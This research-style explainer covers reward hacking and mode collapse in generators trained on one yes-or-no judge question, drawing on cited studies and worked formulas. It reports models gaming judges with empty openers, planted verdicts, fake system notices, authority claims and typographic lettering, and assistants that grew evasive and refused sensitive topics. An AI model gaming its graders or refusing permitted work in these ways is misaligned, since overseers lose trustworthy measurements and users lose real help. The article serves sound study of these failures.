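# Reward hacking and mode collapse in generators trained on a single yes-or-no question

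## What is a single-question reward?

A single-question reward is a training signal for a generative model, based on a second model's answer to one fixed yes-or-no question about each text or image the generator produces. The answer becomes a number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to earn higher numbers. Writing one question in English is cheaper than programming a scoring rule or collecting thousands of human ratings. But the generator may learn to earn a "yes" without acquiring the quality the question asks about, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also end up producing only a handful of near-identical outputs, which they call mode collapse.

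Suppose a developer wants a language model to write hopeful stories. The model being trained is the *generator* (many papers say *policy*), and the *base model* is that model before reward training. A second language model, the *judge*, receives each finished story with the question "Is this story hopeful? Answer yes or no." The *intended attribute* is what the developer had in mind when writing the question, which is roughly the hope a careful reader would find in the story. The training loop contains only the judge's answer, not a measurement of the attribute itself. How well the answer matches the attribute depends on the judge and on the kind of stories the generator has started to write.

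### Where the practice comes from

The practice grew out of attempts to use fewer human labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a chat assistant and still used human feedback for helpfulness, but took its 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from a language model. That model was given two responses and a principle (which of these is less harmful?) and chose (A) or (B). Its choices trained a separate preference model, which supplied the reward, so they reached the generator only indirectly. The researchers also drew at random from sixteen principles, whereas a single-question reward uses one.

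Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, came closer to the pure case. They gave GPT-3 a description of a task, the user's objective, and a text account of what an agent had just done, and asked whether the behaviour met the objective. A parser turned the reply into 0 or 1, which was the reward. The agents played bargaining and matrix games, where an agent may only have to decide whether to accept an offer, so they had far less room to exploit a judge than a story generator has. Even so, the judge's mistakes carried over almost fully to the agents. When the researchers removed a short explanation from the judge's prompt in one bargaining game, labelling accuracy fell by about 32% on average, and the trained agents' accuracy fell by about 29%.

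In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) remarked that in principle any question put to a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) could specify a reward for an image generator. They asked an open question, "what is happening in this image?", and based the reward on the similarity between the model's description and the original prompt. Training for current image generators tends to combine several judges. *WeLM-Image* (2026), for instance, uses four, which score alignment with the prompt, aesthetics, text rendering and visual naturalness. Much of the published evidence on hacking and collapse comes from related setups like these, and how far a result applies to the single-question case depends on which setup produced it.

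### One training step

The developer starts with a batch of prompts, such as "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper." The generator samples several stories for each prompt, say eight, which differ because sampling is random. A script pastes each story into the judge's prompt, adds the question, and converts the reply into a reward of 1 or 0. An algorithm then changes the generator's weights to make the better-rewarded stories more probable and the others less probable. The next step repeats this process with the updated generator.

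In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a generator for 300 steps, with 256 judged outputs per step (8 samples for each of 32 prompts). Their generator was a small language model solving mathematics problems, and their judges saw a reference answer, but the loop was otherwise the same as the one just described, with the judge as the only source of reward.

The dominant algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect and credits an output for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and compares each output with the others for the same prompt. From each reward it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

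advantage of output *i* = (reward of *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight lighthouse stories earn a yes, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each accepted story gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. An accepted story counts for more when few others in its group earned a yes. When all eight earn the same verdict, every advantage is zero, and as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the generator learns nothing about the task from that group. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods need, partly because each advantage depends on the rest of the group. DeepSeekMath drew 64 samples per question. Black and colleagues used a closely related method for images, normalising rewards with a running mean and standard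 deviation for each prompt.

In the standard version, every token of an output receives the same advantage. If a story earned its yes because the keeper forgives his brother, the update strengthens the brother's name and the sunrise in the last line as much as the forgiveness. Over many steps, the effects on these accidental features should cancel out, provided that the features appear equally often in accepted and rejected stories. If the judge is more likely to accept stories with sunrises, the effect on sunrises does not cancel out.

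### Three ways to read the judge

The simplest readout is a sampled verdict, where the judge writes its answer and the developer counts yes as 1 and no as 0. This loses information, since a story that barely passed gets the same reward as one that passed easily. It can also add noise, because a judge that samples its reply may accept a story once and reject it the next time. Kwon and colleagues avoided the noise by running GPT-3 at temperature zero, which makes the model pick its most probable reply.

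A second readout is the probability that the judge model assigns to "yes" as its next token, used directly as a reward between 0 and 1. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) did this with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", though only to rank finished solutions and not to train the model that wrote them. The paper argues that the probability reflects the judge's confidence, so a borderline mistake does less damage than it would if scored as a plain yes. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines both the verdict and the probability as rewards from one judge, which again sees a reference answer. In robotics, *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability of "True" when a vision-language model judges whether a video shows a completed instruction.

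Some evidence suggests that the graded version works better, at least when the judge answers at once. Constitutional AI reports much better results from probabilities than from hard 0-or-1 labels, though again these were used to train its preference model, not the generator directly. The advantage shrinks if the judge reasons aloud before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the final token and the probability is near 0 or 1. Constitutional AI used a crude remedy in that case, clamping the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. The probability is also sensitive to things unrelated to the output. In the robotics work, wrapping the prompt in a chat template substantially reduced performance.

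With graded rewards, GRPO can keep pushing the generator even when all the outputs in a group score nearly the same. Eight yes-or-no verdicts can tie, which stops the learning, but eight probabilities almost never tie exactly. Suppose all eight lighthouse stories score between 0.97 and 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches those differences to the same size as differences between 0.1 and 0.9, so the generator keeps moving towards whatever separates 0.99 from 0.97, which may have very little to do with hope. This follows from the formula alone, and how much it matters in practice depends on the judge and on anything else in the training that limits how far the generator moves.

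The remaining option is a comparison. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) show their judge two images made from the same prompt, ask "Is image 2 better than image 1?", and use the probability of "yes" as the reward. Image 1 comes from a tournament among candidates that the generator produced before reward training. (They also built a variant that scores one image alone, which is closer to the hopeful-story case.) *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes a comparison in which the judge sees two images and a stated goal, and replies 1 if the second is more likely to achieve the goal and 0 otherwise. For stories, the question would become "Is story 2 more hopeful than story 1?" A clearly hopeful story can still lose this comparison, so the reward keeps pushing the generator towards *more* hope, whereas the plain question would stop pushing once a story was hopeful enough.

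### With and without a reference answer

Many judges in this literature are given a reference answer, but the judge of hopeful stories is not. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) write their judge as a function J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is a problem, a\* a reference answer and o the generator's response. The judge decides whether o agrees with a\*, and a YES gives a reward of 1. Without an a\*, the judge of hopeful stories must decide what counts as hopeful as well as whether a story qualifies. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the general problem that developers have to build the reward from the prompt and the response alone when exact references are missing or insufficient.

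When a question has a reference answer, researchers can often check the judge independently. Lyu and colleagues ran a rule-based answer checker during training, hidden from the generator, and used it to count how many rewarded outputs were wrong. The checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. Nobody has such a checker for hope, which probably explains why the cleanest experiments use mathematics.

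A judge can be fooled even when it has a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues first noticed this when one of their training runs failed. The generator had stopped solving problems and was producing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and a judge with 72 billion parameters kept accepting them even though it had the correct answer. Judges without a reference answer are probably no harder to fool, though this is an inference from the reference-based case.

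### The objective

Training on the judge's answer alone maximises expected reward. Developers often add a second term that charges the generator for drifting away from the base model. In the notation of Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, with q for the generator's distribution over outputs, a for the base model's and r(y) for the reward of output y, the objective is:

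J(q) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ a)

The expectation is over the generator's outputs y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over those same outputs. It is zero when the generator still behaves exactly like the base model, and it grows as the generator favours outputs that the base model would rarely write. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Dymetman traces the formula to control theory of the 2000s and its use on language models to 2019. The formula has an exact optimum, which is a reweighted copy of the base model.

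Some arithmetic shows what the penalty does. Imagine a generator that has come to write one story and nothing else, a story to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million. The divergence is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. With β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.69, which eats up most of the 1 that a guaranteed yes pays. A real story of several hundred words is far less probable than one in a million, so the actual charge would be much steeper. At β = 0 there is no charge at all. (DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04, but GRPO applies the penalty inside the loss and averages it over tokens, so that figure does not translate directly into this formula.)

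The penalty measures how far the generator has moved from the base model, not whether its output has the intended attribute. A bleak story with one cheerful sentence at the end may be quite close to what the base model would have written, in which case the penalty is small. Many training runs also omit the penalty. Lyu and colleagues set it to zero. Black and colleagues left it out, and for their qualitative results they chose by eye the last version of each model before its images began to deteriorate.

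### Reward hacking and mode collapse

*Reward hacking* occurs when the reward rises without a matching rise in the intended attribute. *Mode collapse* occurs when the generator's outputs concentrate on a few forms even though many others would be acceptable. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

A generator can collapse without hacking its reward. It might find a story in which a widow plants an orchard that she will not live to see bear fruit, and a neighbour's child promises to look after it. It then writes this story for every prompt, making the widow a lighthouse keeper when the prompt asks for a lighthouse. The story is plainly hopeful, so the judge is right to answer yes each time. Dymetman shows that when rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no KL penalty, a generator that repeats one valid output scores as well as one that preserves the base model's full variety of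 valid outputs. Black and colleagues saw a milder collapse in generated images. Training on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" made the pictures much more faithful to the prompts, as intended, but nearly all of them also drifted towards a cartoon style that nobody had asked for. The researchers guessed that the base model's training data mostly show such scenes as cartoons, or that simple cartoons are easier for the judge to recognise.

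A generator can hack the reward without collapsing. Suppose it writes about a shipwreck, a lawsuit and a failing bakery, with plots, characters and styles as varied as they were before training. Every story is bleak until a closing line, worded differently each time, says that better days are coming. The judge accepts them all, though a careful reader would call few of them hopeful. Black and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded an image generator for drawing a given number of animals. It learned to write the number into the picture, and one image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

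The failed run of Zhao and colleagues showed both reward hacking and mode collapse. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, nearly all of them empty openers, while the divergence from the base model rose sharply. Constitutional AI describes a milder combination, in which over-trained assistants put stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their replies to provocative prompts.

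Reward hacking and mode collapse often occur together, so some researchers infer one from the other. Wu and colleagues treat low reward variance late in training as a sign that the generator has been hacking and that its outputs have become uniform. This may well be a useful warning sign in their setting, where rewards are graded. But reward variance directly measures only the spread of the scores, not of the outputs. A generator that wrote a thousand different, truly hopeful stories and earned a yes for every one would have zero reward variance.

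## Can a generator exploit the wording of the question?

A generator receives a prompt, such as "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper", but not the question that the judge answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator according to the rewards. So the generator can exploit the wording only by trial and error, when some of its outputs happen to earn a yes because of how the developer phrased the question. Outputs can also earn an undeserved yes for reasons that have little to do with the phrasing, so it helps to distinguish four cases.

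The judge may have a *blind spot*. If it accepts a "story" that consists only of the word "Story:", the question's wording is probably not the cause, since the same output would probably pass if the developer had asked about suspense. The output may contain a *planted verdict*, as when a bleak story ends with the line "Answer: yes". That line copies the judge's answer format, and it might stop working if the developer asked for a 1 or a 0. The output may rely on *favoured words*. A bleak story sprinkled with "hope" and "hopeful" might pass because the question contains one of those words, and fail if the developer asked whether things could still get better for the characters. Or the output may show *literal compliance*. A story in which cheerful people go on a cheerful picnic and look forward to the next one is hopeful by most definitions, but the developer wanted hope that survives some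 hardship.

The judge is correct to accept the picnic story, because the question requires too little. A more careful judge would catch the empty story, the planted verdict and the sprinkled vocabulary, but it would still accept the picnic. The categories can overlap, since a story that closes with "This is a hopeful story" both states a verdict and repeats the favoured word, but most published cases fall fairly clearly into one of them.

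### Blind spots

One well-documented example is a training run by Zhao and colleagues that collapsed. The generator was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family with about ten times as many parameters. The generator was trained on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, and the judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, with a KL penalty whose initial weight of 0.01 was too weak to prevent the collapse.

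The researchers then gave the trained generator 5,000 other questions from the same collection. In 94.26% of cases it replied only "Thought Process:", and in another 3% only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the rest were similar opening phrases with no solution after them. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct. A model of this size would probably have scored lower if it had tried to solve the problems, so the empty replies probably earned it more reward.

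Careless instructions to the judge do not seem to be the cause. In follow-up tests, Zhao and colleagues gave general-purpose judges a prompt that told them to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A reply that consists of "Thought process:" is plainly incomplete. They tried ten replies of this sort: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each served as the answer to every problem in five test sets, two of general reasoning and three of mathematics. None of the ten replies answers anything, so every yes is a false positive. The judges, most of them from 2024 and 2025, gave these rates:

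| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages hide how much a grader's acceptance of empty answers varies with the problem set and the answer's wording. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on none of the problems in a broad multi-subject set, but on 57.7% of those in MATH, a set of harder high-school mathematics. General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned for grading and tested with its own prompt, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but "Solution" on 0.1%. A developer who tried two or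 three empty answers on one kind of problem could easily miss the one the grader accepts.

Checking the judge against people on ordinary answers would not reveal the problem either. On real attempts at the same kinds of problem, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and GPT-4o at 0.90. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect. These scores are good, but the sample contained answers that a normal model writes, and a generator in training soon stops writing those.

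Small changes to the wording of an answer can greatly change how often it passes, even when the question stays the same. Zhao and colleagues searched a corpus of about 1.5 million short sentences for phrases close in meaning to the English openers, and tried some of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, "Solution:" passed 36.6% of the time and "The solution" 7.6%.

It is not settled why a capable model would accept a colon as the answer to an arithmetic problem. The researchers noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the problem itself and compared its result with the reference, ignoring the answer it was supposed to grade. They suspect that other large judges do the same. The results of Lyu and colleagues fit this explanation poorly, because several of their judges accepted empty answers at high rates even though they were given only the submitted answer and the reference,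 with no problem to solve. These results also weaken the case that a judge of hopeful stories would be fairly safe from this flaw because it has no problem to solve and no reference to match.

### Newer judges

Lyu and colleagues tested judges with fourteen fixed replies, each on 471 mathematics problems. Two of the models they tested came out in 2026. One, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone opening brace ("{") on 84.7% of the problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2%, and a fake system notice on 0.6%. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, the single word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other replies.

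These figures are not directly comparable with the older ones because the two teams used different problems and judge prompts, and the newer judges did not see the problems. Results for Qwen2.5-7B, which both teams tested, suggest how much the set-up matters. It accepted "Thought process:" on between 3.9% and 24.2% of the problems in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, depending on the test set, and on 86% in the audit by Lyu and colleagues.

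Within that audit, though, Qwen2.5-7B and the two newer models received the same prompt, so their results can be compared fairly. Acceptance of "Thought process:" fell from 86% for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, to 3.2% and 1.5% for the newer ones. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the lone brace on 69% of problems, Qwen3.8-27B on none, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on more than 69%. A generator needs only one flaw to exploit, and although the newer models have mostly lost the one that researchers publicised in 2025, at least one of them still has another that is just as easy to exploit.

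The clean result for Qwen3.8-27B also covers only fourteen strings. Lyu and colleagues report that a string's acceptance rate can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings, so a judge that rejects "Thought process:" may still accept a similar string that nobody has tried. I read the audit as evidence that a developer can now find a judge without the known blind spots, which is useful, but it doesn't rule out unknown ones.

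A blind spot does harm only if the generator produces the matching output. The base model used by Lyu and colleagues produced patterns from their fourteen families in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they had to plant the patterns through fine-tuning before exploitation took hold. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed without any planted patterns, probably because "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin a solution. A generator that often begins this way only has to stop early to produce the exploit, whereas few solutions consist only of a brace.

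### Planted verdicts

An answer can also include text meant to dictate the judge's verdict. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics generators against model judges that saw a reference answer, then collected hacking patterns to test a range of judges. Lyu and colleagues took thirteen of their fourteen families from this collection, and as they describe them, most state or demand a verdict. Some give a single verdict word or repeat a verdict several times. Others disguise the verdict in markup, another language or look-alike letters. Others address the grader directly, sometimes in the style of a system message. The rest assure the judge that the answer is correct, either by claiming authority or by introducing a proof without giving it.

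These probably work because a judge is a language model that reads the developer's instructions and the generator's answer as one continuous text, and has to infer which parts to obey and which to assess. When the answer already contains a verdict, repeating it is a natural continuation. The same applies to the judge of hopeful stories, because the story sits next to the question in its prompt and a sentence in the story can look like part of the instructions.

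It is harder to say how much the patterns' success depends on matching the judge's own format. Many of them contain "Final Decision: Yes", the phrase General-Verifier is prompted to use when an answer is correct. But most of the judges in the audit were prompted to output a 1 or a 0. Lyu and colleagues report acceptance rates for three of the patterns on one of these judges, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A sham explanation of why the answer is correct passed on 90% of the problems, a claim of authority on 61%, and a fake system notice requiring "Final Decision: Yes" on about 30%. The notice did worst, but it used the wrong format for this judge, so the comparison doesn't properly test whether copying the format helps.

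An attacker can plant a verdict, but there is weaker evidence that a generator comes up with one unaided. In the training runs of Huang and colleagues, the dominant exploits were empty symbols and gibberish, and the researchers added the other families to broaden the probe. Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns they studied, and reward training then amplified some of them, including sham explanations and claims of authority, until they displaced honest attempts. So a generator that has already learned to write verdicts, perhaps from text about grading in its training data, may well keep doing so. For stories, I expect this to be rare at the start, since very few stories end with a remark to an examiner.

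The script that reads the judge's reply can also be at fault. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives an example from a field report on systems that rewrite their own prompts. One language model graded code from 1 to 5, and a second repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its grades closer to reference scores. At one point the second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any grades, and the script silently filled in a 3 for every grade. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real grades, so the system promoted the broken instructions as the best version. A story generator cannot edit the judge's instructions, but it may produce a story that leads the judge to discuss hope at length without saying yes or no. If the script counts every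 reply without a "no" as a yes, such stories will earn a reward.

### Favoured words

Wahi also describes an optimiser that found wording the judge was more likely to pass. An agent read contract clauses, decided whether each one broke a rule, and wrote a rationale. A judge passed the rationale if it was equivalent in meaning to one written by a human reviewer. The optimiser, again a language model, rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the pass rate. The resulting prompt made the agent add a stock preamble to every rationale, full of the official terms for different kinds of violation. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defective clauses did not change.

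Judges in the same project also made the opposite mistake. In one contract, an agent correctly flagged a clause that imposed a revenue target. The human reviewer had objected that such a target belongs in a different type of contract, while the agent objected that it was not something the contractor could control and deliver. Both are reasonable grounds for flagging the clause, but the judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. A judge that gave more weight to words than to meaning would make roughly these two mistakes, passing weak rationales that contain the expected terms and failing good ones that lack them.

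I would treat this case with caution. The optimiser changed a prompt, not a model's weights, so no reward training took place. It was also a language model that could reason about what the judge seemed to reward, whereas a generator in reinforcement learning receives only a number for each output and has to find the vocabulary by chance, though it gets many more attempts. The favoured terms came from a reference rationale and a rule book, not from a yes-or-no question. The test suites were also small. Those scored in this way had fewer than 20 cases each, and no single count of cases below 65 produces both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two percentages probably come from different sets of cases. The direction of the change is believable, but I would not put much weight on its size.

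Black and colleagues did train the weights of the image generator that produced the misspelt turtle picture. The judge, a vision-language model called LLaVA, described the picture instead of answering yes or no. The reward came from BERTScore, which measured how well LLaVA's description reproduced the content of the prompt. If the prompt asked for six turtles, the reward rose when the description mentioned six turtles. The generator could achieve this by drawing six turtles or by writing "sixx ttutttas" above eight of them.

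Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack. Earlier image-recognition models were already known to have this weakness and can mistake a written label for the thing it names. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, was an early system that was bad at lettering, but a rough approximation of the words was apparently enough to fool LLaVA. The researchers show examples but do not say how often this happened.

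Unlike "Thought process:", the favoured words here change with the prompt. A request for five wolves would call for different lettering, so the generator had learned a tactic it could adapt to each request, and a search for repeated phrases would not find it. The same tactic might work against a judge that answers "Does this image show six turtles? Answer yes or no", since that judge would also read the words in the picture. The experiment did not include such a judge.

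The textual equivalent would be a story in which characters keep talking about hope while nothing in the plot justifies it. None of these studies measured this. In other experiments, generators have discovered biases that researchers deliberately built into judges, so a generator can find such a preference when one exists. Those experiments don't establish how strongly an ordinary judge prefers stories that contain the question's own words.

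### Literal compliance

Some of the best evidence for literal compliance comes from human raters. Before *Constitutional AI*, its developers at Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses, and had trained an assistant on the choices. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is completely harmless. The assistant became evasive, giving replies of this kind whenever a sensitive topic came up. As *Constitutional AI* explains, the instruction probably produced a large amount of data that favoured evasion. The workers could read perfectly well and answered the question in front of them. The question just failed to mention that the assistant should also engage with the user. (The paper adds another possible cause, which is that workers chose the more *harmful* response at each step of the conversations they were having.)

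For later comparisons, the researchers told workers to prefer the response that was not evasive when two were similarly harmless. Under the new wording, the older type of assistant was rated less harmless in the later stages of its training, though it had seemed to improve under the earlier wording. The researchers suspect that growing evasiveness caused the decline. However, they used the new wording only in the comparison tests and did not retrain the older assistant on answers collected under it.

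Replacing the workers with a language model did not remove the problem. The over-trained assistants in *Constitutional AI* learned from a language model's choices. They added stock reassurances and could become overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts. One of them, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then called the user "valued and worthy exactly as you are", though the user had not asked for comfort. One of the principles given to the judge was to prefer the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A reassurance is polite and friendly and rarely makes a reply more harmful, so between two otherwise equal replies, the one with the reassurance should tend to win, whatever the user asked.

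That reading is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The reward came from a preference model trained on choices made under sixteen principles, together with human choices about helpfulness, so one cannot trace the stock phrases to any one wording. The assistants also gave more extreme responses under the same wording when the researchers did not clamp the near-certain verdicts of a judge that wrote out its reasoning, so overconfident labels may have contributed as much to the phrases as the word "friendly" did. The experiments date from 2022, and a current judge might detect that the comfort is out of place.

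With hopeful stories, I would worry most about literal compliance, where a story fits the wording of the question but not its intent. "Hopeful" can describe a character's mood, the final scene, or the reader's state of mind on finishing. If a generator settles on the easiest of these, probably a pleasant final scene, a yes will be correct under one reading of the question. Better judges will not help much, because the story does fit the question as written.

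### Does the wording matter?

Most of the exploitation that researchers have measured does not depend on the criterion's wording. The high false-positive rates come from blind spots, which persisted even when the prompt told the judge to reject incomplete answers. Planted verdicts work because the judge fails to separate the answer from its own instructions, and the only wording they might depend on is the answer format. In the contract case, the vocabulary came from a reference text, not the question. Only literal compliance and the use of favoured words from the question exploit the wording itself, and the evidence for both is a few observations without controls.

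This may reflect what researchers have studied more than how common the problem is. Most careful measurements use mathematics, where the judge decides whether an answer matches a reference. That question leaves little room for interpretation, so a generator has fewer chances to satisfy it literally and miss the point than it would with a question about hope. I suspect that exploiting the wording is a larger share of the problem for single-question rewards than the published cases suggest, but nobody has counted.

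None of these studies compared two generators trained on different wordings of the same question with everything else fixed. The closest attempt is in *Constitutional AI*, where the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses. They say this seemed to improve behaviour "qualitatively" but give no measurements.

Zhao and colleagues changed the judge's prompt but did not train a generator on the result. They told judges to reason step by step before answering, and took the majority of five verdicts. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Because they introduced the new prompt and the voting together, the wording alone may not be responsible. Still, the result suggests that a prompt that improves one judge can make another worse, even within the same model family.

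Wahi rewrote a code-grading prompt four times, adding tighter definitions, caps on the score for known defects, and an instruction to verify each step. Exact agreement with the reference scores started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. A fifth change left the rubric alone but made the judge write its rationale before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. The test had only 54 code directories, so the four rewrites changed the number of exact matches by at most two, and the change of order raised it by five. A model had also supplied most of the reference scores. These results give some reason to doubt that careful rephrasing is enough to repair a judge, but they do not show what a generator would learn from each version.

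A developer could easily run the missing experiment by training one set of generators on "Is this story hopeful?" and another on "Does this story give the reader reason to expect that things will improve?", with the same judge, base model and prompts, and several random seeds for each. The judge would then assess every finished story under both questions, and human readers who know what the developer wanted would assess it too. If stories pass under the question used to train their generator but fail under the other, and the readers also reject them, that would suggest the generator exploited the wording. If they pass under both and the readers still reject them, the problem is more likely the judge, or a reading of "hopeful" that both questions allow. Several seeds are necessary because two generators trained on identical wording may also write different stories.

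## Why do outputs collapse when many answers would earn a yes?

As the orchard story showed, a generator can collapse even when the judge is always right. Part of the cause is the training objective, and the rest is what a network can represent and how its updates compound.

### Without a KL penalty

Dymetman showed that a 0-or-1 reward with no KL penalty scores a generator that repeats one accepted story as highly as one that writes many different accepted stories. This explains why the objective doesn't protect variety, but something else must cause variety to fall, because a generator could keep writing different stories without losing any reward.

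Outputs can collapse when the judge is more confident in some acceptable stories than in others. If the reward is the judge's probability of answering yes, those stories earn different rewards. Unless two stories tie for the highest score, the generator can maximize expected reward only by writing the highest-scoring story every time.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

With any positive β, the objective J(q) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ a) has exactly one optimum, even when many outputs earn the same reward. Dymetman calls it the tilted distribution:

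p_β(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here a(y) is the base model's probability for output y, and Z is the constant that makes p_β's probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives J(q) = β · [log Z − KL(q ‖ p_β)]. Since Z does not depend on the generator, the score is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals p_β. So training with a KL penalty amounts to matching the generator to p_β.

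With a 0-or-1 reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, exp(1/β), and leaves the rejected ones unchanged before renormalising. The accepted outputs therefore keep their proportions relative to one another. Dymetman's example has five possible outputs, labelled A to E here, with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The judge accepts A, B and C. As β approaches 0, the probabilities of D and E approach 0, and those of A, B and C approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are their base probabilities divided by 0.50. This limit is the *filtered model*. It is the closest to the base model of all the generators that produce only accepted outputs.

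The filtered model also has a small penalty. Its divergence from the base model is −log(share of base outputs that the judge accepts), or about 0.69 when the judge accepts half. At β = 0.05, its penalty is therefore only 0.035, compared with 0.69 for the generator that repeated a one-in-a-million story, so it scores much higher. At β = 0.001, the penalties are 0.0007 and 0.014. The filtered model still scores higher, but by little more than a hundredth of the reward for one yes.

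Binary rewards rarely require such a small β. By Dymetman's formula, a β of about 0.23 is enough for the optimum to earn a yes 90% of the time if the judge accepts a tenth of the base model's outputs, and about 0.45 is enough if it accepts half. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. Implementations scale the penalty differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many runs use a far weaker penalty than they need for a high acceptance rate.

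Researchers disagree about whether the filtered model is diverse enough to aim for. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat it as the ideal target because it keeps every correct answer the base model can give. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that it also keeps the base model's biases. If two outputs earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. So if 95% of the base model's hopeful stories end at sunrise, 95% of the filtered model's stories will too. GX-Chen and colleagues would call that a collapsed target. Reward training didn't cause this narrowness, and a developer could find the same pattern by reading only the base model's accepted stories.

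### Why a graded reward is worse

Now replace the verdicts in the five-output example with yes-probabilities. Suppose the judge gives A 0.90, B 0.95 and C 0.99, and gives D and E practically 0. Every accepted output is a clear yes. The tilted distribution then comes out as follows:

| | A | B | C | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Filtered model (0-or-1 reward, β near 0) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
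| Yes-probability, β = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 | less than 0.0001 |
| Yes-probability, β = 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | practically 0 |

At β = 0.1 the generator still writes all three accepted outputs. At β = 0.01 it writes C about 98% of the time, although B's yes-probability is only 0.04 lower. GX-Chen and colleagues give the reason in a formula for any two outputs at the optimum:

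log(p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂)) = log(a(y₁)/a(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The reward gap between two outputs is divided by β and added to the logarithm of their probability ratio, so the ratio grows exponentially with the gap. C's lead of 0.04 over B multiplies their ratio by about 1.5 at β = 0.1 and by about 55 at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally common before training.

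The same formula gives the value of β at which two outputs become equally likely. B is more common in the base model but C scores slightly higher, and they are equally likely at a β of about 0.2. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a prediction in a small simulation with two clusters of good outputs, one more common in the base model and the other better rewarded. The formula predicted a crossover at a β of 0.132, and the more likely cluster in the optimised generator changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

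A real generator can write far more than five stories, and their base probabilities differ by enormous factors, so β = 0.01 would not usually put nearly all the probability on one story. But the same arithmetic applies to kinds of story. Suppose 5% of the hopeful stories end at sunrise, and the judge gives those 0.99 and the others 0.95. The optimum has about 7% sunrise endings at β = 0.1, about 74% at 0.01, and more than 99% at 0.005. The plots leading up to the sunrise would be as varied as before, because the tilt doesn't change proportions among stories with equal scores.

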